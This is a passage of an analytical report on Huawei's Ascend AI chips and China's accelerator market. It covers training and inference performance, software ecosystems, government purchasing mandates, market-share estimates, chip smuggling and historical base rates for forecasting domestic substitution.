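Here F is the number of calculations the model needs per token (a word or part of a word), R is the number of tokens processed per second, n is the number of chips and P is each chip's peak speed. In training, F is roughly six times the number of parameters the model uses per token.

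*Pangu Ultra MoE* (Huawei's Pangu Team, 2025) reports training a model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascend chips. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, so it uses only 39 billion parameters for each token. The system processed 1.46 million tokens per second. At six operations per active parameter per token, each chip did about 57 trillion useful operations per second. Huawei reports 30% utilisation.

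The table sets this beside the DeepSeek run and a recent Nvidia result from *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

| Source | Kind of training | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pangu Ultra MoE* | Pre-training | About 6,000 Ascends | 30.0%, up from 18.9% on about 4,000 |
| *SLAI T-Rex* | Post-training | Ascend 910Cs in CloudMatrix 384 systems | 34.2%, up from 11.7% |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Pre-training | Nvidia B300s | 21% |

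Both Ascend runs reached higher utilisation than the Nvidia run, but this does not show that CANN is better than CUDA, because a slower chip needs less data per second and so is easier to keep busy. At 21% utilisation, each B300 did about 470 trillion useful operations per second, roughly eight times as many as each chip in the Pangu run, counted the same way. The B300 is also a much newer chip, and the runs trained different models.

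Researchers also count the calculations differently, so differences of a few percentage points between teams mean little. The Beam figure leaves out the core of the attention calculation, which made up only about 2% of that model's total. *ForgeTrain* (2026) puts the same part at 26.5% for a much smaller model trained on Ascend.

The gains from tuning are better evidence, because they compare a team's results with its own starting point. The DeepSeek run started from an open-source recipe, and tuning almost tripled its utilisation. A buyer who used that recipe without further tuning would get about a third as much work from the same chips, so an estimate of output in H100e can be about three times what an inexperienced buyer achieves. That loss would more than cancel the doubling in speed Huawei plans for each new generation of Ascend.

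Such tuning takes a lot of expert work. Huawei first simulated about 10,000 versions of Pangu to find a design that suited its chips. It then raised utilisation by 59% by managing memory better, cutting the time the Ascends spent waiting for the ordinary processors that direct them, merging kernels, and running 95% of the communication at the same time as calculations. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports that many of the same methods brought a 35% gain for a smaller Huawei model. Other companies may not be able to design their models around Ascend or call on so many of Huawei's engineers. Huawei and its partners produced both Ascend results in the table, so neither is an independent test.

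### Linking many weaker chips

Huawei tries to make up for slower chips by linking more of them, which requires a very fast network. In CloudMatrix 384, four of the 16 racks hold only switches. Zuo and colleagues report that data moves between machines at over 97% of the speed it moves within one. Each Ascend chip can send 400 gigabytes per second to the others, compared with 900 for each chip in Nvidia's NVL72. But the Ascend keeps its rate across more than five times as many chips, while an Nvidia chip's rate falls to 100 gigabytes per second once data leaves the rack.

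This design suits mixture-of-experts models, which constantly send tokens to experts on other chips. According to DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), computation can completely hide this traffic for DeepSeek-V4-Pro if a chip does no more than 6,144 operations for every byte it can send. The Ascend 910C does about 3,750 at its peak 8-bit speed, so its links are fast enough. Li and Luo's measurements support this, since traffic between experts made up only 14.5% of communication time.

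Other traffic was a much bigger problem. Before tuning, all communication together took up 52% of the chips' working time in that run. Most of it came from combining partial results across chips and from passing data between groups of chips that held different layers of the model. The team had to split the model so finely partly because each die had only 64 gigabytes of memory. More memory per chip, which Huawei lacks, would therefore have reduced the load on the network.

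Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, will link up to 8,192 chips, and the Atlas 960 is due to link 15,488 in late 2027. At this size, Huawei can no longer give every chip a full-speed path to every other. Epoch AI describes the Atlas 950 as a hierarchy of 64 chips to a rack, 16 racks to a pod and eight pods in total. Huawei says each chip can send data into the network at one terabyte per second, but data bound for a distant chip may arrive much more slowly. Huawei has not published the figures needed to calculate the difference. Software must keep the heaviest traffic between nearby chips, so CANN has to manage more in a larger system.

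Larger systems also use more power. In addition to the extra chips, they have to power more switches and the optical modules that link their racks, where Nvidia's current racks use copper cables. The switches and modules also take up space, but do none of the model's calculations.

Clusters with more chips also break down more often. If each chip, together with its links, fails once every five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 B300s would have a failure about every four hours. Matching its peak speed would take about 67,500 Ascend 950s, which would have a failure about every 40 minutes. A failure can stop a whole training run, which the developers then restart from the last saved copy. Restarts reduce utilisation even on Nvidia's chips. In the Beam run, the slow steps after each restart lowered average utilisation from 21% to 18%.

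### Pre-training and post-training on Ascend

Pre-training builds a model from an enormous amount of text and usually needs more computing power than any other single run. Post-training adjusts the resulting model to follow instructions or do particular tasks. Both update the model's parameters, while inference only uses them to answer requests.

Pangu Ultra MoE is the best-documented case of large-scale pre-training on Ascend. In Huawei's own tests, it performs about as well as DeepSeek's R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025. It scored 81.3% on the 2024 questions from an American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1, and scored slightly lower than R1 on one programming test. So Ascend chips can train a large, capable model. But the run is better evidence about Huawei's engineering than about Chinese manufacturing, because Huawei developed the model, chips and software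 together, and TSMC may have made most of the dies in the Ascend chips of that period.

DeepSeek, by contrast, struggled to train its R2 model on Ascend. According to Epoch AI, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Neither company has published a technical account, so the cause could have been unstable hardware, missing kernels, slow communication or some combination of these. The two cases are compatible because Huawei could choose a model that suited its chips, while DeepSeek needed the chips to run a model it had designed for other purposes.

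In June 2026 the Shenzhen government announced that a team had post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Huawei chips. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) lists Huawei and three Shenzhen research institutions as partners, but not DeepSeek. The project appears to be the one Li and Luo describe. The team updated all of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters, which is technically harder than the common shortcut of changing only a few. The post-training raised the model's average score on a set of planning and scheduling problems from 70% to 77%.

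This is progress since the R2 attempt, because the team used a complicated model that Huawei had not designed. But this kind of post-training uses far less data than pre-training. One stage used only about 10,000 examples, and a short run has fewer chances to fail. The project therefore does not show that DeepSeek could now pre-train its next model on Ascend. In September 2026 The Straits Times reported, in *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, that leading Chinese developers still relied largely on Nvidia chips for training and used more domestic ones to run the finished models.

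### Running finished models

Inference is easier to move to Ascend. A developer can tune a system for one finished model and then use it for months, and a failure interrupts some users' requests without ruining weeks of training. Zuo and colleagues tested the full version of DeepSeek-R1 on 256 Ascend 910Cs and compared the results with published figures for Nvidia chips:

| System | Tokens of prompts read per second per chip | Tokens of answers written per second per chip |
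|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C, Huawei's system | 5,655 | 1,943 |
| Nvidia H100, SGLang software | 6,288 | 2,172 |
| Nvidia H800, DeepSeek's own service | 4,026 | 1,850 |

The 910C did about 90% as much work as the H100 in both stages, even though its rated speed is only about 76% as high. Software does not seem to have slowed the 910C here. But the test favours Huawei in some ways. Its engineers tuned their own system and took the Nvidia results from other people's reports. The H800 figures come from a service with real users, whose requests vary more than those in a test. The paper's headline figure of 6,688 tokens per second for reading prompts is a projection that assumes the work is spread perfectly evenly across the chips.

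Huawei's system also converted the model to 8-bit whole numbers, because the 910C does not support the 8-bit format that DeepSeek used. The conversion took some engineering work, but the model's accuracy on 16 tests stayed close to that of DeepSeek's own service.

Each chip's output depends on how fast users want their answers. In the test above, each user received a new token about every 50 milliseconds. When the engineers cut this interval to 15 milliseconds, each chip could serve fewer users at once, and its output fell from 1,943 tokens per second to 538. Other accelerators have the same trade-off, but it matters more to a company that cannot easily buy extra chips.

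DeepSeek is now planning a much larger deployment. The Straits Times reports that it wants at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs to run its models at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and it would match the combined peak speed of only about 24,000 B300s. Huawei has raised the 950DT's price by 60%, citing a shortage of components. For inference, supply now seems to limit buyers more than software does.

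### Is CUDA's advantage shrinking?

Huawei has put CANN's operator libraries in a public repository, where outside developers can inspect, fix and add kernels. This should shorten the wait for kernels when a new kind of model appears. Some Chinese developers are also relying less on CUDA. DeepSeek wrote most of V4's specialised kernels in TileLang, a programming language that hides many of a chip's details. Its method for overlapping calculation with communication sped up inference by 50% to 73% in tests on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. However, DeepSeek published only the CUDA version of the method's code, and it still checks its TileLang kernels against CUDA ones.

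The Ascend 950 adds hardware support for SIMT, the execution model CUDA programmers know. This should make it easier to port code that depends on many separate threads, such as code for the scattered memory access in sparse attention. CUDA programs still will not run unchanged, because the chip has its own memory layout and libraries, and programmers will have to retune kernels for speed. The older 910Cs do not benefit from the new SIMT support.

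AI could reduce the work of writing kernels much further. Early results were poor because language models had been trained on far more CUDA code than Ascend code. *AscendCraft* (Ge and Xu, 2026) found that models rarely produced a correct Ascend kernel when writing it directly. When the models first wrote in a simpler intermediate language and then translated the result, 46.2% of the kernels were at least as fast as PyTorch's ordinary step-by-step mode.

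Gao and colleagues review other methods that have improved quickly. One stores lessons from earlier attempts and raised the share of correct kernels from 11% to 83%. Another used special training to raise the share of medium-difficulty tasks with at least one compiling kernel in ten attempts from zero to 95.5%. The second figure measures only compilation, and a kernel that compiles can still give wrong answers or run slowly.

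*AscendGYM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could speed up 17 working Ascend kernels. About 70% of the combinations of model and coding tool achieved an average speedup of less than 1.2 times, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, using the company's own coding tool, sped up all 17 kernels and more than doubled the speed of seven. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 achieved an average speedup of 1.69 times with one tool but only 1.05 times with another. These were the easiest 17 of 48 tasks, and the other 31 include the sparse attention kernels that slowed down DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

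An AI agent worked on those kernels in the DeepSeek training run. It made one simple normalisation kernel almost 12 times as fast, but the slowest sparse attention kernel only about 1.2 times as fast. The attention kernel took up 17% of calculation time, so the improvement saved about 3% of total calculation time. Rewriting kernels one at a time therefore speeds up a whole training run only slightly, unless agents can also improve the most time-consuming kernels and the communication between chips. *ForgeTrain* makes some progress on this with AI-built training software for both the H100 and Ascend, though its Ascend models have a billion parameters or fewer.

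CUDA's advantage seems to be shrinking for kernels, which used to be the most expensive part of switching. It has shrunk less for large training runs, where developers also need reliable systems and engineers who have dealt with the same failures before. Nvidia gained that experience by working closely with leading AI companies, whose demanding programs exposed faults in its products. Epoch AI expects that Chinese developers could do the same for Huawei, since their shortage of computing power gives them good reason to get the most out of each chip. But as long as they pre-train on Nvidia chips, most of their feedback to Huawei will be about inference.

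The Chinese effort is also divided among chipmakers. Cambricon, Baidu, Alibaba and Biren make their own AI chips, and a kernel tuned for Ascend is of little use on those chips. A developer that buys whatever chips it can get may have to support several kinds, while nearly all of Nvidia's customers improve the same software. Languages such as TileLang could reduce this duplication if every chipmaker supports them well. AI agents could also reduce it by writing a separate version for each chip, but Nvidia's engineers can use the same agents, which have more existing Nvidia code to learn from.

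Nvidia's hardware is also improving. The company says its new Rubin generation does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell, and it plans to double the total link speed within a rack with each generation. Even if CANN became as good as CUDA, the gap in chip speed would remain.

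## Purchasing rules and market counts

Government policy, as well as speed and software, affects which accelerators Chinese companies choose. Since 2025 the Chinese government has discouraged some purchases of Nvidia chips, blocked others and subsidised data centres that use domestic chips. These measures are demand mandates, which push or force buyers towards domestic products.

### What Beijing has told buyers

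China has published very little about these measures. Most of the evidence comes from news reports citing unnamed officials or company staff, so several dates below are the dates of the reports.

| Measure | Date | Issued by | Buyers covered | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discouragement of Nvidia's H20 | July–August 2025 | Internet regulator and other agencies | Technology companies, especially for government work | Advice |
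| Electricity subsidies | November 2025 | Provinces including Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia | Large data centres with domestic chips | Incentive |
| Ban on foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres | November 2025 | Unnamed regulators | New projects with any state money | Order |
| Procurement list with Huawei and Cambricon | December 2025 | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Public bodies and state-owned companies | Guidance |
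| Approval of each H200 purchase | 2026 | National Development and Reform Commission | All buyers | Binding |
| 80% domestic core technology | By July 2026 | Central government | Data centres in a five-year national plan | Reported condition |

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the US export limits of October 2023. The United States began requiring a licence for it in April 2025, then agreed in July to let sales resume. That month, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over security concerns about the chip, according to Caixin Global (2025). The internet regulator announced the summons publicly, and no other step in the H20 episode has an official text. Bloomberg reported in August that officials had also sent companies notices discouraging them from using the chip.

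Fortune (2025) reported that by late August some Chinese customers had American licences, but Nvidia had shipped nothing under them. Nvidia and the US government had also not finalised an agreement to share 15% of the revenue, so Beijing's advice was not the only obstacle.

The ban for state-funded data centres is much stricter. Reuters reported that projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel their orders, while regulators would decide case by case on projects further along. It was unclear whether the ban applied in every province. Some local governments had already favoured Chinese chips. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026) describes a wave of local computing centres in 2025, many with implicit instructions to buy Chinese.

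The electricity subsidies offset the higher power use of domestic chips. The Financial Times reported that these chips used 30% to 50% more electricity than the H20 for the same output, and that the subsidies cut power bills by up to half. At the full subsidy, a data centre with domestic chips would pay 25% to 35% less for power than an unsubsidised one with H20s.

The 80% requirement could matter most because it applies to so much spending. *Chinese companies are ditching Nvidia’s advanced accelerators for domestic AI suppliers* (Gao, 2026) reports that China is allocating about 2 trillion yuan ($294 billion) to data centres over five years, with domestic companies supplying at least 80% of core technologies such as chips. That is about $59 billion a year, though some of it will pay for buildings and power. The effect on Nvidia depends largely on how officials measure the 80%. If they count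 all core technology together, a data centre could buy Chinese servers, memory and network equipment and still spend the remaining fifth on Nvidia chips. If they apply the rule to accelerators separately, data centres could buy far fewer Nvidia chips.

### What the market counts measure

IDC counted about 4 million accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025. According to Khaleej Times, Nvidia shipped 2.2 million of them, AMD 160,000 and Chinese vendors 1.65 million. Huawei shipped 812,000, close to the 800,000 that Epoch AI estimates from the supply of parts. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, came next among Chinese vendors with 265,000, followed by Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlunxin with about 116,000 each.

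TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025) reports a widely quoted Bernstein forecast that Nvidia's share would fall from 66% in 2024 to 54% in 2025 and 8% in 2026, when Huawei would have about 50% and AMD 12%. Tom's Hardware adds that domestic suppliers together would meet around 80% of demand. By June 2026, Bernstein had lowered its estimate of Nvidia's 2025 share to about 40%, roughly level with Huawei's, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026).

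Gao reports a third kind of figure, from a Bloomberg Intelligence survey of 60 executives at Chinese software, finance, manufacturing and retail companies.

| Source | Period | Domestic vendors | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC, cards shipped | 2025 | 41% | 20% | 55% |
| Bernstein, as reported in December 2025 | 2025 | – | – | 54% |
| Bernstein, as reported in June 2026 | 2025 | – | about 40% | about 40% |
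| Bernstein, forecast | 2026 | about 80% | about 50% | about 8% |
| Executive survey, accelerator budgets | July 2026 | 30% | – | – |
| Executive survey, planned budgets | Next 12 months | 46% | – | – |

IDC's figure for Huawei's 2025 market share and Bernstein's later estimate differ by a factor of two. Counting revenue instead of cards probably does not explain the gap. Huawei earned $7.5 billion from AI processors that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026), or about $9,200 for each of IDC's 812,000 cards. To earn the same amount from 2.2 million cards, Nvidia would have had to charge about $3,400 each, which is implausibly low for AI hardware. Bernstein may have left out many of the Nvidia cards that IDC counted, or given more weight to faster chips.

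The H20's rated speed is only about 15% of an H100's, compared with about 80% for Huawei's 910C. If all of Nvidia's 2.2 million cards had been H20s, they would have supplied about 330,000 H100e, while the 653,000 910Cs that Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to ship would have supplied more than 500,000. Nvidia's actual mix was surely more varied, and the H20's rated speed understates its inference performance because it has fast memory. Still, domestic vendors could have supplied most of the computing power in officially sold chips with a minority of the cards.

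The choice of which chips to include could matter even more in 2026. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with the export controls. The cards' combined list price is more than $35 billion, nearly three times the $12 billion that Huawei expects to earn from AI processors in 2026. DIGITIMES expects Chinese vendors to make 2.12 million high-end accelerators in 2026. If Nvidia delivered all of the graphics cards within a year and an analyst counted them with those accelerators, the domestic share would be 41%, the same as in IDC's count for 2025. Without the graphics cards, the domestic share could be above 80%.

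Bernstein's forecast for Nvidia looks too low even without those cards, at least if its market shares are measured by revenue. If Huawei's $12 billion were half the market, Nvidia's 8% would be worth about $1.9 billion. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre chips to China in the three months to 25 October alone.

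Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said around the company's September 2026 conference that it had already overtaken Nvidia in China. He qualified the claim in Eastmoney's *华为徐直军：昇腾中国市场份额已超英伟达 中国芯片自主化是必然之路* (2026), saying that Nvidia's share there is hard to count and that Ascend "should" be ahead in the data Huawei can collect. The claim is plausible for official sales of data-centre chips, since Huawei expects to ship about 1.5 million Ascends in 2026 and Nvidia has sold few H200s in China. But Huawei has an interest in the result and has not published its data.

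The executives in the survey expect a much slower change than Bernstein does. They reported how they would divide their budgets, not how many chips they would receive, and most work outside the internet companies that buy the most accelerators. With only 60 respondents, the averages could easily be several percentage points off. The survey is more useful as evidence about ordinary companies, which still planned to spend more than half of their accelerator budgets on foreign products.

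### Smuggled and rented Nvidia chips

Counts of official sales miss chips that enter China illegally. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, uses 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, that is 750,000 to a million chips. Even if none were faster than an H100, they would roughly match the 880,000 H100e that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026, although the smuggled chips arrived over several years.

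The total relies on proprietary data, but Nanos and colleagues also use public trade statistics. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan reports exporting to China. The two governments record trade differently. When a server made in Taiwan travels through Malaysia, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia, while China records an import of Taiwanese origin. The gap therefore shows that servers are reaching China indirectly, though some of these shipments may be legal.

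The prices are more revealing, because servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, far more than ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues value this trade at no less than about $11 billion in 2026. At $400,000 per server and eight chips in each, that would be about 220,000 chips. This evidence is strong but indirect, because an average price doesn't show which chips are in a particular shipment. Nanos and colleagues also believe that most of the smuggled chips come by another route, re-exports from the United States.

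Adding 220,000 cards to IDC's 2025 total would lower the domestic share only from 41% to 39%. The drop could be far larger if share were measured by computing power, since one B300 is almost as fast as seven Ascend 950s.

Unofficial prices suggest that buyers still want more Nvidia chips than they can get. AsiaOne reports that sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $880,000) for a server with eight H200s by the end of October 2026, around three times the price a year earlier. Servers with newer Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan.

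The market counts also exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. An analyst at Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that overseas data centres supply about 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back*). If domestic chips provided 41% of the computing power inside China, they would provide only about 29% of the total available to Chinese companies. The lower figure is the better measure of how much Chinese developers depend on Nvidia, but rentals don't matter for forecasting who sells chips in China.

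### Did the controls create Nvidia's rivals?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued that export controls helped Chinese competitors by removing Nvidia from their market. ABC News quotes him as saying that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls and that its Chinese rivals have since become "giants". In April 2026 he told an interviewer that conceding the market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Huang has a commercial reason to say so. Nvidia told investors in 2025 that the controls had reduced its expected revenue by $8 billion in a single quarter.

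The opposing view is that China had chosen self-reliance anyway. Its government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made domestic chips a goal of its *Made in China 2025* plan a year later. CXMT and YMTC were both founded in 2016. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in October 2018, seven months before the United States restricted Huawei's suppliers.

These facts show that China would have had an AI chip industry without the controls, but not that the industry would have had many customers. If Huang's 95% is even roughly right, years of industrial policy had persuaded few Chinese companies to give up Nvidia before the controls gave them a reason to. Crosignani and colleagues found that restricted Chinese companies turned to domestic suppliers, which supports this part of Nvidia's argument.

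But the controls on tools, memory and foreign foundries also make it harder for Huawei to serve the customers it has gained. In Huxiu's *华为轮值董事长：晟腾中国份额已超英伟达，当前瓶颈是供货* (2026), Xu says that Huawei sells every chip it can make and that its future depends on supply rather than on promoting Ascend. So allowing Nvidia to sell more chips in China would probably not reduce Huawei's sales much now. It could still slow Huawei later by lowering its prices, which would leave it less money to invest, and by giving developers less reason to improve CANN.

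### The H200 as a test

If the American controls were the main reason Chinese companies bought domestic chips, relaxing them should have brought many buyers back to Nvidia. President Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales, and BIS changed its licensing policy in January. By May the United States had approved sales to about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

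A senior American trade official told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received the first substantial deliveries in the summer, about 10,000 chips each, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. Each company's allowance could be as many as 100,000 chips, but regulators wanted most of them to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run them.

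By November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval of large-scale imports. At one H100e each, they equaled about two thirds of the computing power Epoch AI expects from Huawei's entire 2026 output. Later that month Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed H200s and other chips of that generation to China. It gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

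The companies wanted the chips, since they placed orders and buyers were paying high prices on the unofficial market, but their government held the chips back. This is good evidence that by 2026 Beijing would accept a shortage of computing power to protect its chip industry, and that lifting American controls would not simply restore Nvidia's old position.

According to The Information, as cited by AsiaOne, officials nevertheless told some companies in July that they could buy limited quantities of foreign chips for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should prefer Chinese chips for inference. This division makes sense for a government that wants both leading AI models and a domestic chip industry, because Ascend chips are already much more competitive in inference than in training.

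American conditions also kept the chips out of China. Tom's Hardware (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Beijing had told companies to use Nvidia chips mainly in their overseas operations, while American officials required them to use the chips only in China. A company could not obey both governments. The United States also collected a 25% tariff on each chip.

The episode cannot show what Beijing would have done if the United States had never imposed controls. Chinese officials had watched Washington ban, allow and tax the H20 within a few months, and may have refused to depend on the H200 because they expected another reversal. In that case, the earlier controls would have caused the refusal even though Washington had since relaxed them. The episode also cannot show how Beijing would respond to an offer of Nvidia's newest chips, because refusing those would mean giving up much more.

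### What buyers did after November 2026

The remote-access rule of November 2026 cut many Chinese companies off from computing power they were using or planning to use. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the company's next models, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). Kok and colleagues report that Alibaba's chief executive said the company could reduce its long-term target for new data centres. A quarter earlier, Alibaba had been increasing its capital spending by 60% a year.

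Suppliers and lenders reacted within days. Banks paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would have served ByteDance. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips.

Chinese chipmakers cannot quickly fill the gap. SMIC is running at 98% of capacity, and DeepSeek and other buyers face waits of more than a year for the latest chips, according to an analyst at Maybank quoted by Kok and colleagues. He expects Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to cope best because they invested early in their own data centres and hardware. Start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax may have to rent computing power from larger rivals.

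Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, projected that the computing power available to Chinese companies through overseas data centres would grow from about 1 million H100e at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. That increase is twice what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. Xu expects the worldwide shortage of AI chips to last until about 2029, and possibly longer in China.

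The rule may also hurt some of the companies that should benefit from it, because it makes it harder for Chinese designers to use foreign foundries and packaging plants. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) reports that Biren says it has replaced the affected parts and services with domestic or in-house ones, while Iluvatar CoreX and Enflame say production is continuing normally. But shares in Biren, Iluvatar CoreX and two other designers fell. If these companies all move to SMIC, they will compete with Huawei for scarce wafers.

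Buyers can adapt more easily in inference. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, Tao (2026) quotes a Chinese industry analyst who says that companies that had planned to run their models on H200s must now revise those plans, and that a long halt could speed up the move to domestic chips. Tao writes for Global Times, a state-run newspaper, but the prediction is reasonable. Domestic vendors will probably gain market share in 2027 because Nvidia is selling less, even if SMIC and CXMT produce no more than they would have without the rule.

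## Base rates, published forecasts and their record

Epoch AI forecasts Huawei's output by adding up dies, memory and packages. A forecaster can also set the details aside and ask how long similar projects took. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky recommended this in the 1970s, because people who plan from details tend to overlook delays they cannot picture. Kahneman's own example was a team writing a school textbook in Israel, whose members expected to finish in about two years but took eight. After they made that estimate, one of them recalled that comparable teams had taken seven to ten years and that about 40% had never finished.

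The Danish planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a procedure called reference-class forecasting, which he applied to roads and railways. The forecaster picks a set of past cases, records how all of them turned out, including the failures, and uses the middle and spread of the results as a starting estimate. The forecaster then adjusts the estimate for whatever is unusual about the new case.

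### Years to a product, a home market and the frontier

The table counts years from the start date in brackets. "Frontier" means leading or nearly leading the world in output or technology. For solar panels and polysilicon, it means half of world production.

| Case | First product | Half of home supply | Frontier | Foreign tools | Pace of the frontier | Software lock-in | Demand mandates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
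| Telephone switches (1982) | 10 | about 20 | about 30 | Available | Slow | Weak | Some |
| Solar panels (2001) | 1 | – | 9 | Available | Slow | None | None at first |
| Polysilicon (2002) | 3 or less | 9 | 15 | Available, but know-how secret | Slow | None | Import duties from 2013 |
| Flash memory, YMTC (2016) | 3 | Unknown | about 10 | Restricted from 2022 | Fast | None | Few known |
| DRAM, CXMT (2016) | 3 | Not after 10 | Not after 10 | Partly restricted from 2022 | Fast | None | Few known |
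| Soviet mainframes (late 1960s) | about 4 | At once | Never | Restricted | Fast | Strong | Complete |
| Chinese jet engines (1987) | over 20 | Not in airliners | Not yet | Restricted | Slow | None | Strong for fighters |
| AI accelerators (2018) | – | Probably 8 or 9 | Not after 8 | Restricted | Fast | Strong | Strong since 2025 |

The time to a first product is a poor guide to how quickly domestic suppliers then gain market share. CXMT took a third as long to make a working chip as the switch makers took to make their first product, but it is still far from supplying half of China's DRAM. The figures also depend on the start date, because measuring from the HJD-04's launch would take ten years off every later figure for switches.

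The table includes the last two cases before accelerators because a list of famous Chinese successes would make substitution look faster than it usually is.

Western governments restricted computer sales to the Soviet bloc through a joint committee called CoCom. In the late 1960s, Soviet leaders decided to copy IBM's System/360, announced in 1964, partly so that their machines could run its software. The first Soviet-bloc copies appeared in about 1972, by which time IBM was already selling its successor. Soviet engineers copied that too, but they still hadn't caught up when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

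Domestic and allied factories nevertheless supplied nearly all Soviet computers throughout, because users could buy little else. By market share, this was one of the most complete cases of import substitution in computing. The Soviet case is a poor model of Chinese industry in other ways. Soviet factories followed a plan and had no competitors, whereas Huawei, Cambricon and Alibaba compete for the same customers, and many of China's engineers have worked or studied abroad.

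**Jet engines.** China began developing its WS-10 fighter engine in about 1987. It entered service in large numbers only around 2010, and early versions were unreliable, so the air force kept buying Russian engines for its newest fighters for years. China's C919 airliner began carrying passengers in 2023 with engines from CFM International, an American-French venture. The state had money, a guaranteed customer and a strong military motive, but engine makers learn much of their craft from long tests and failures in service. Chipmakers get faster feedback, because each wafer gives them dozens or hundreds of dies to test within months.

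Some projects fail before they produce anything, while others survive after losing years. Wuhan Hongxin, a foundry set up in 2017, promised 14-nanometre and then 7-nanometre chips, but ran out of money in 2020 and closed without making either. Fujian Jinhua could not begin mass production of DRAM as planned after the United States cut off its supply of tools, yet Epoch AI expects it to have meaningful HBM capacity by 2030.

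Solar panels, flash memory, polysilicon and switches took about 9, 10, 15 and 30 years to reach the frontier, a median of roughly 12. Adding the slow cases of DRAM, Soviet mainframes and jet engines raises the median to 15 years if CXMT reaches the frontier by 2031, and higher if it does not. Counting from the first Ascend in 2018, China's AI chips would reach the frontier in 2033 if they took 15 years and in 2048 if they took 30.

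Seven cases cannot support a precise estimate, especially when two of them come from the solar industry. The conditions in the other columns suggest adjusting towards the later date. Among the four cases with restricted tools, only flash memory has come close to the frontier, and it depends least on fine lithography. Software lock-in was strong only for Soviet mainframes, where engineers got around it by copying the leader's interface. Huawei is building its own software instead. It told its September 2026 conference that 5,270 developers use its AI chip tools each month, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Nvidia reports millions of CUDA developers, but it counts registrations rather than monthly users, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

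The reference class gives less reason for pessimism about the home market. Domestic producers can quickly take most of that market when there are mandates and a shortage of imports, whatever the quality of their products, as happened in the Soviet Union.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Some forecasts about Chinese chips have been too high and others too low. The table includes one by IC Insights, a market-research firm that TechInsights later absorbed, and one by the bank Morgan Stanley.

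| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | 2015 | 70% domestic supply of core components by 2025 | 23% for chips in 2023 |
| IC Insights | January 2021 | 19.4% of China's chips made in China by 2025 | 23% in 2023 |
| US Commerce Department | June 2025 | At most 200,000 Huawei AI chips in 2025 | About 800,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 Huawei AI chips in 2025 | About 800,000 |
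| McGuire, median case | December 2025 | 400,000 Huawei AI chips in 2025 | About 800,000 |
| Morgan Stanley | 2025 | 82% self-sufficiency in AI chips by 2027 | 41% of cards in 2025 |
| Cambricon | By December 2025 | 500,000 of its own AI chips in 2026 | Not yet known |
| Huawei | September 2025 | Ascend 960 in the fourth quarter of 2027 | Now due in the first and third quarters |

#### Self-sufficiency in all chips

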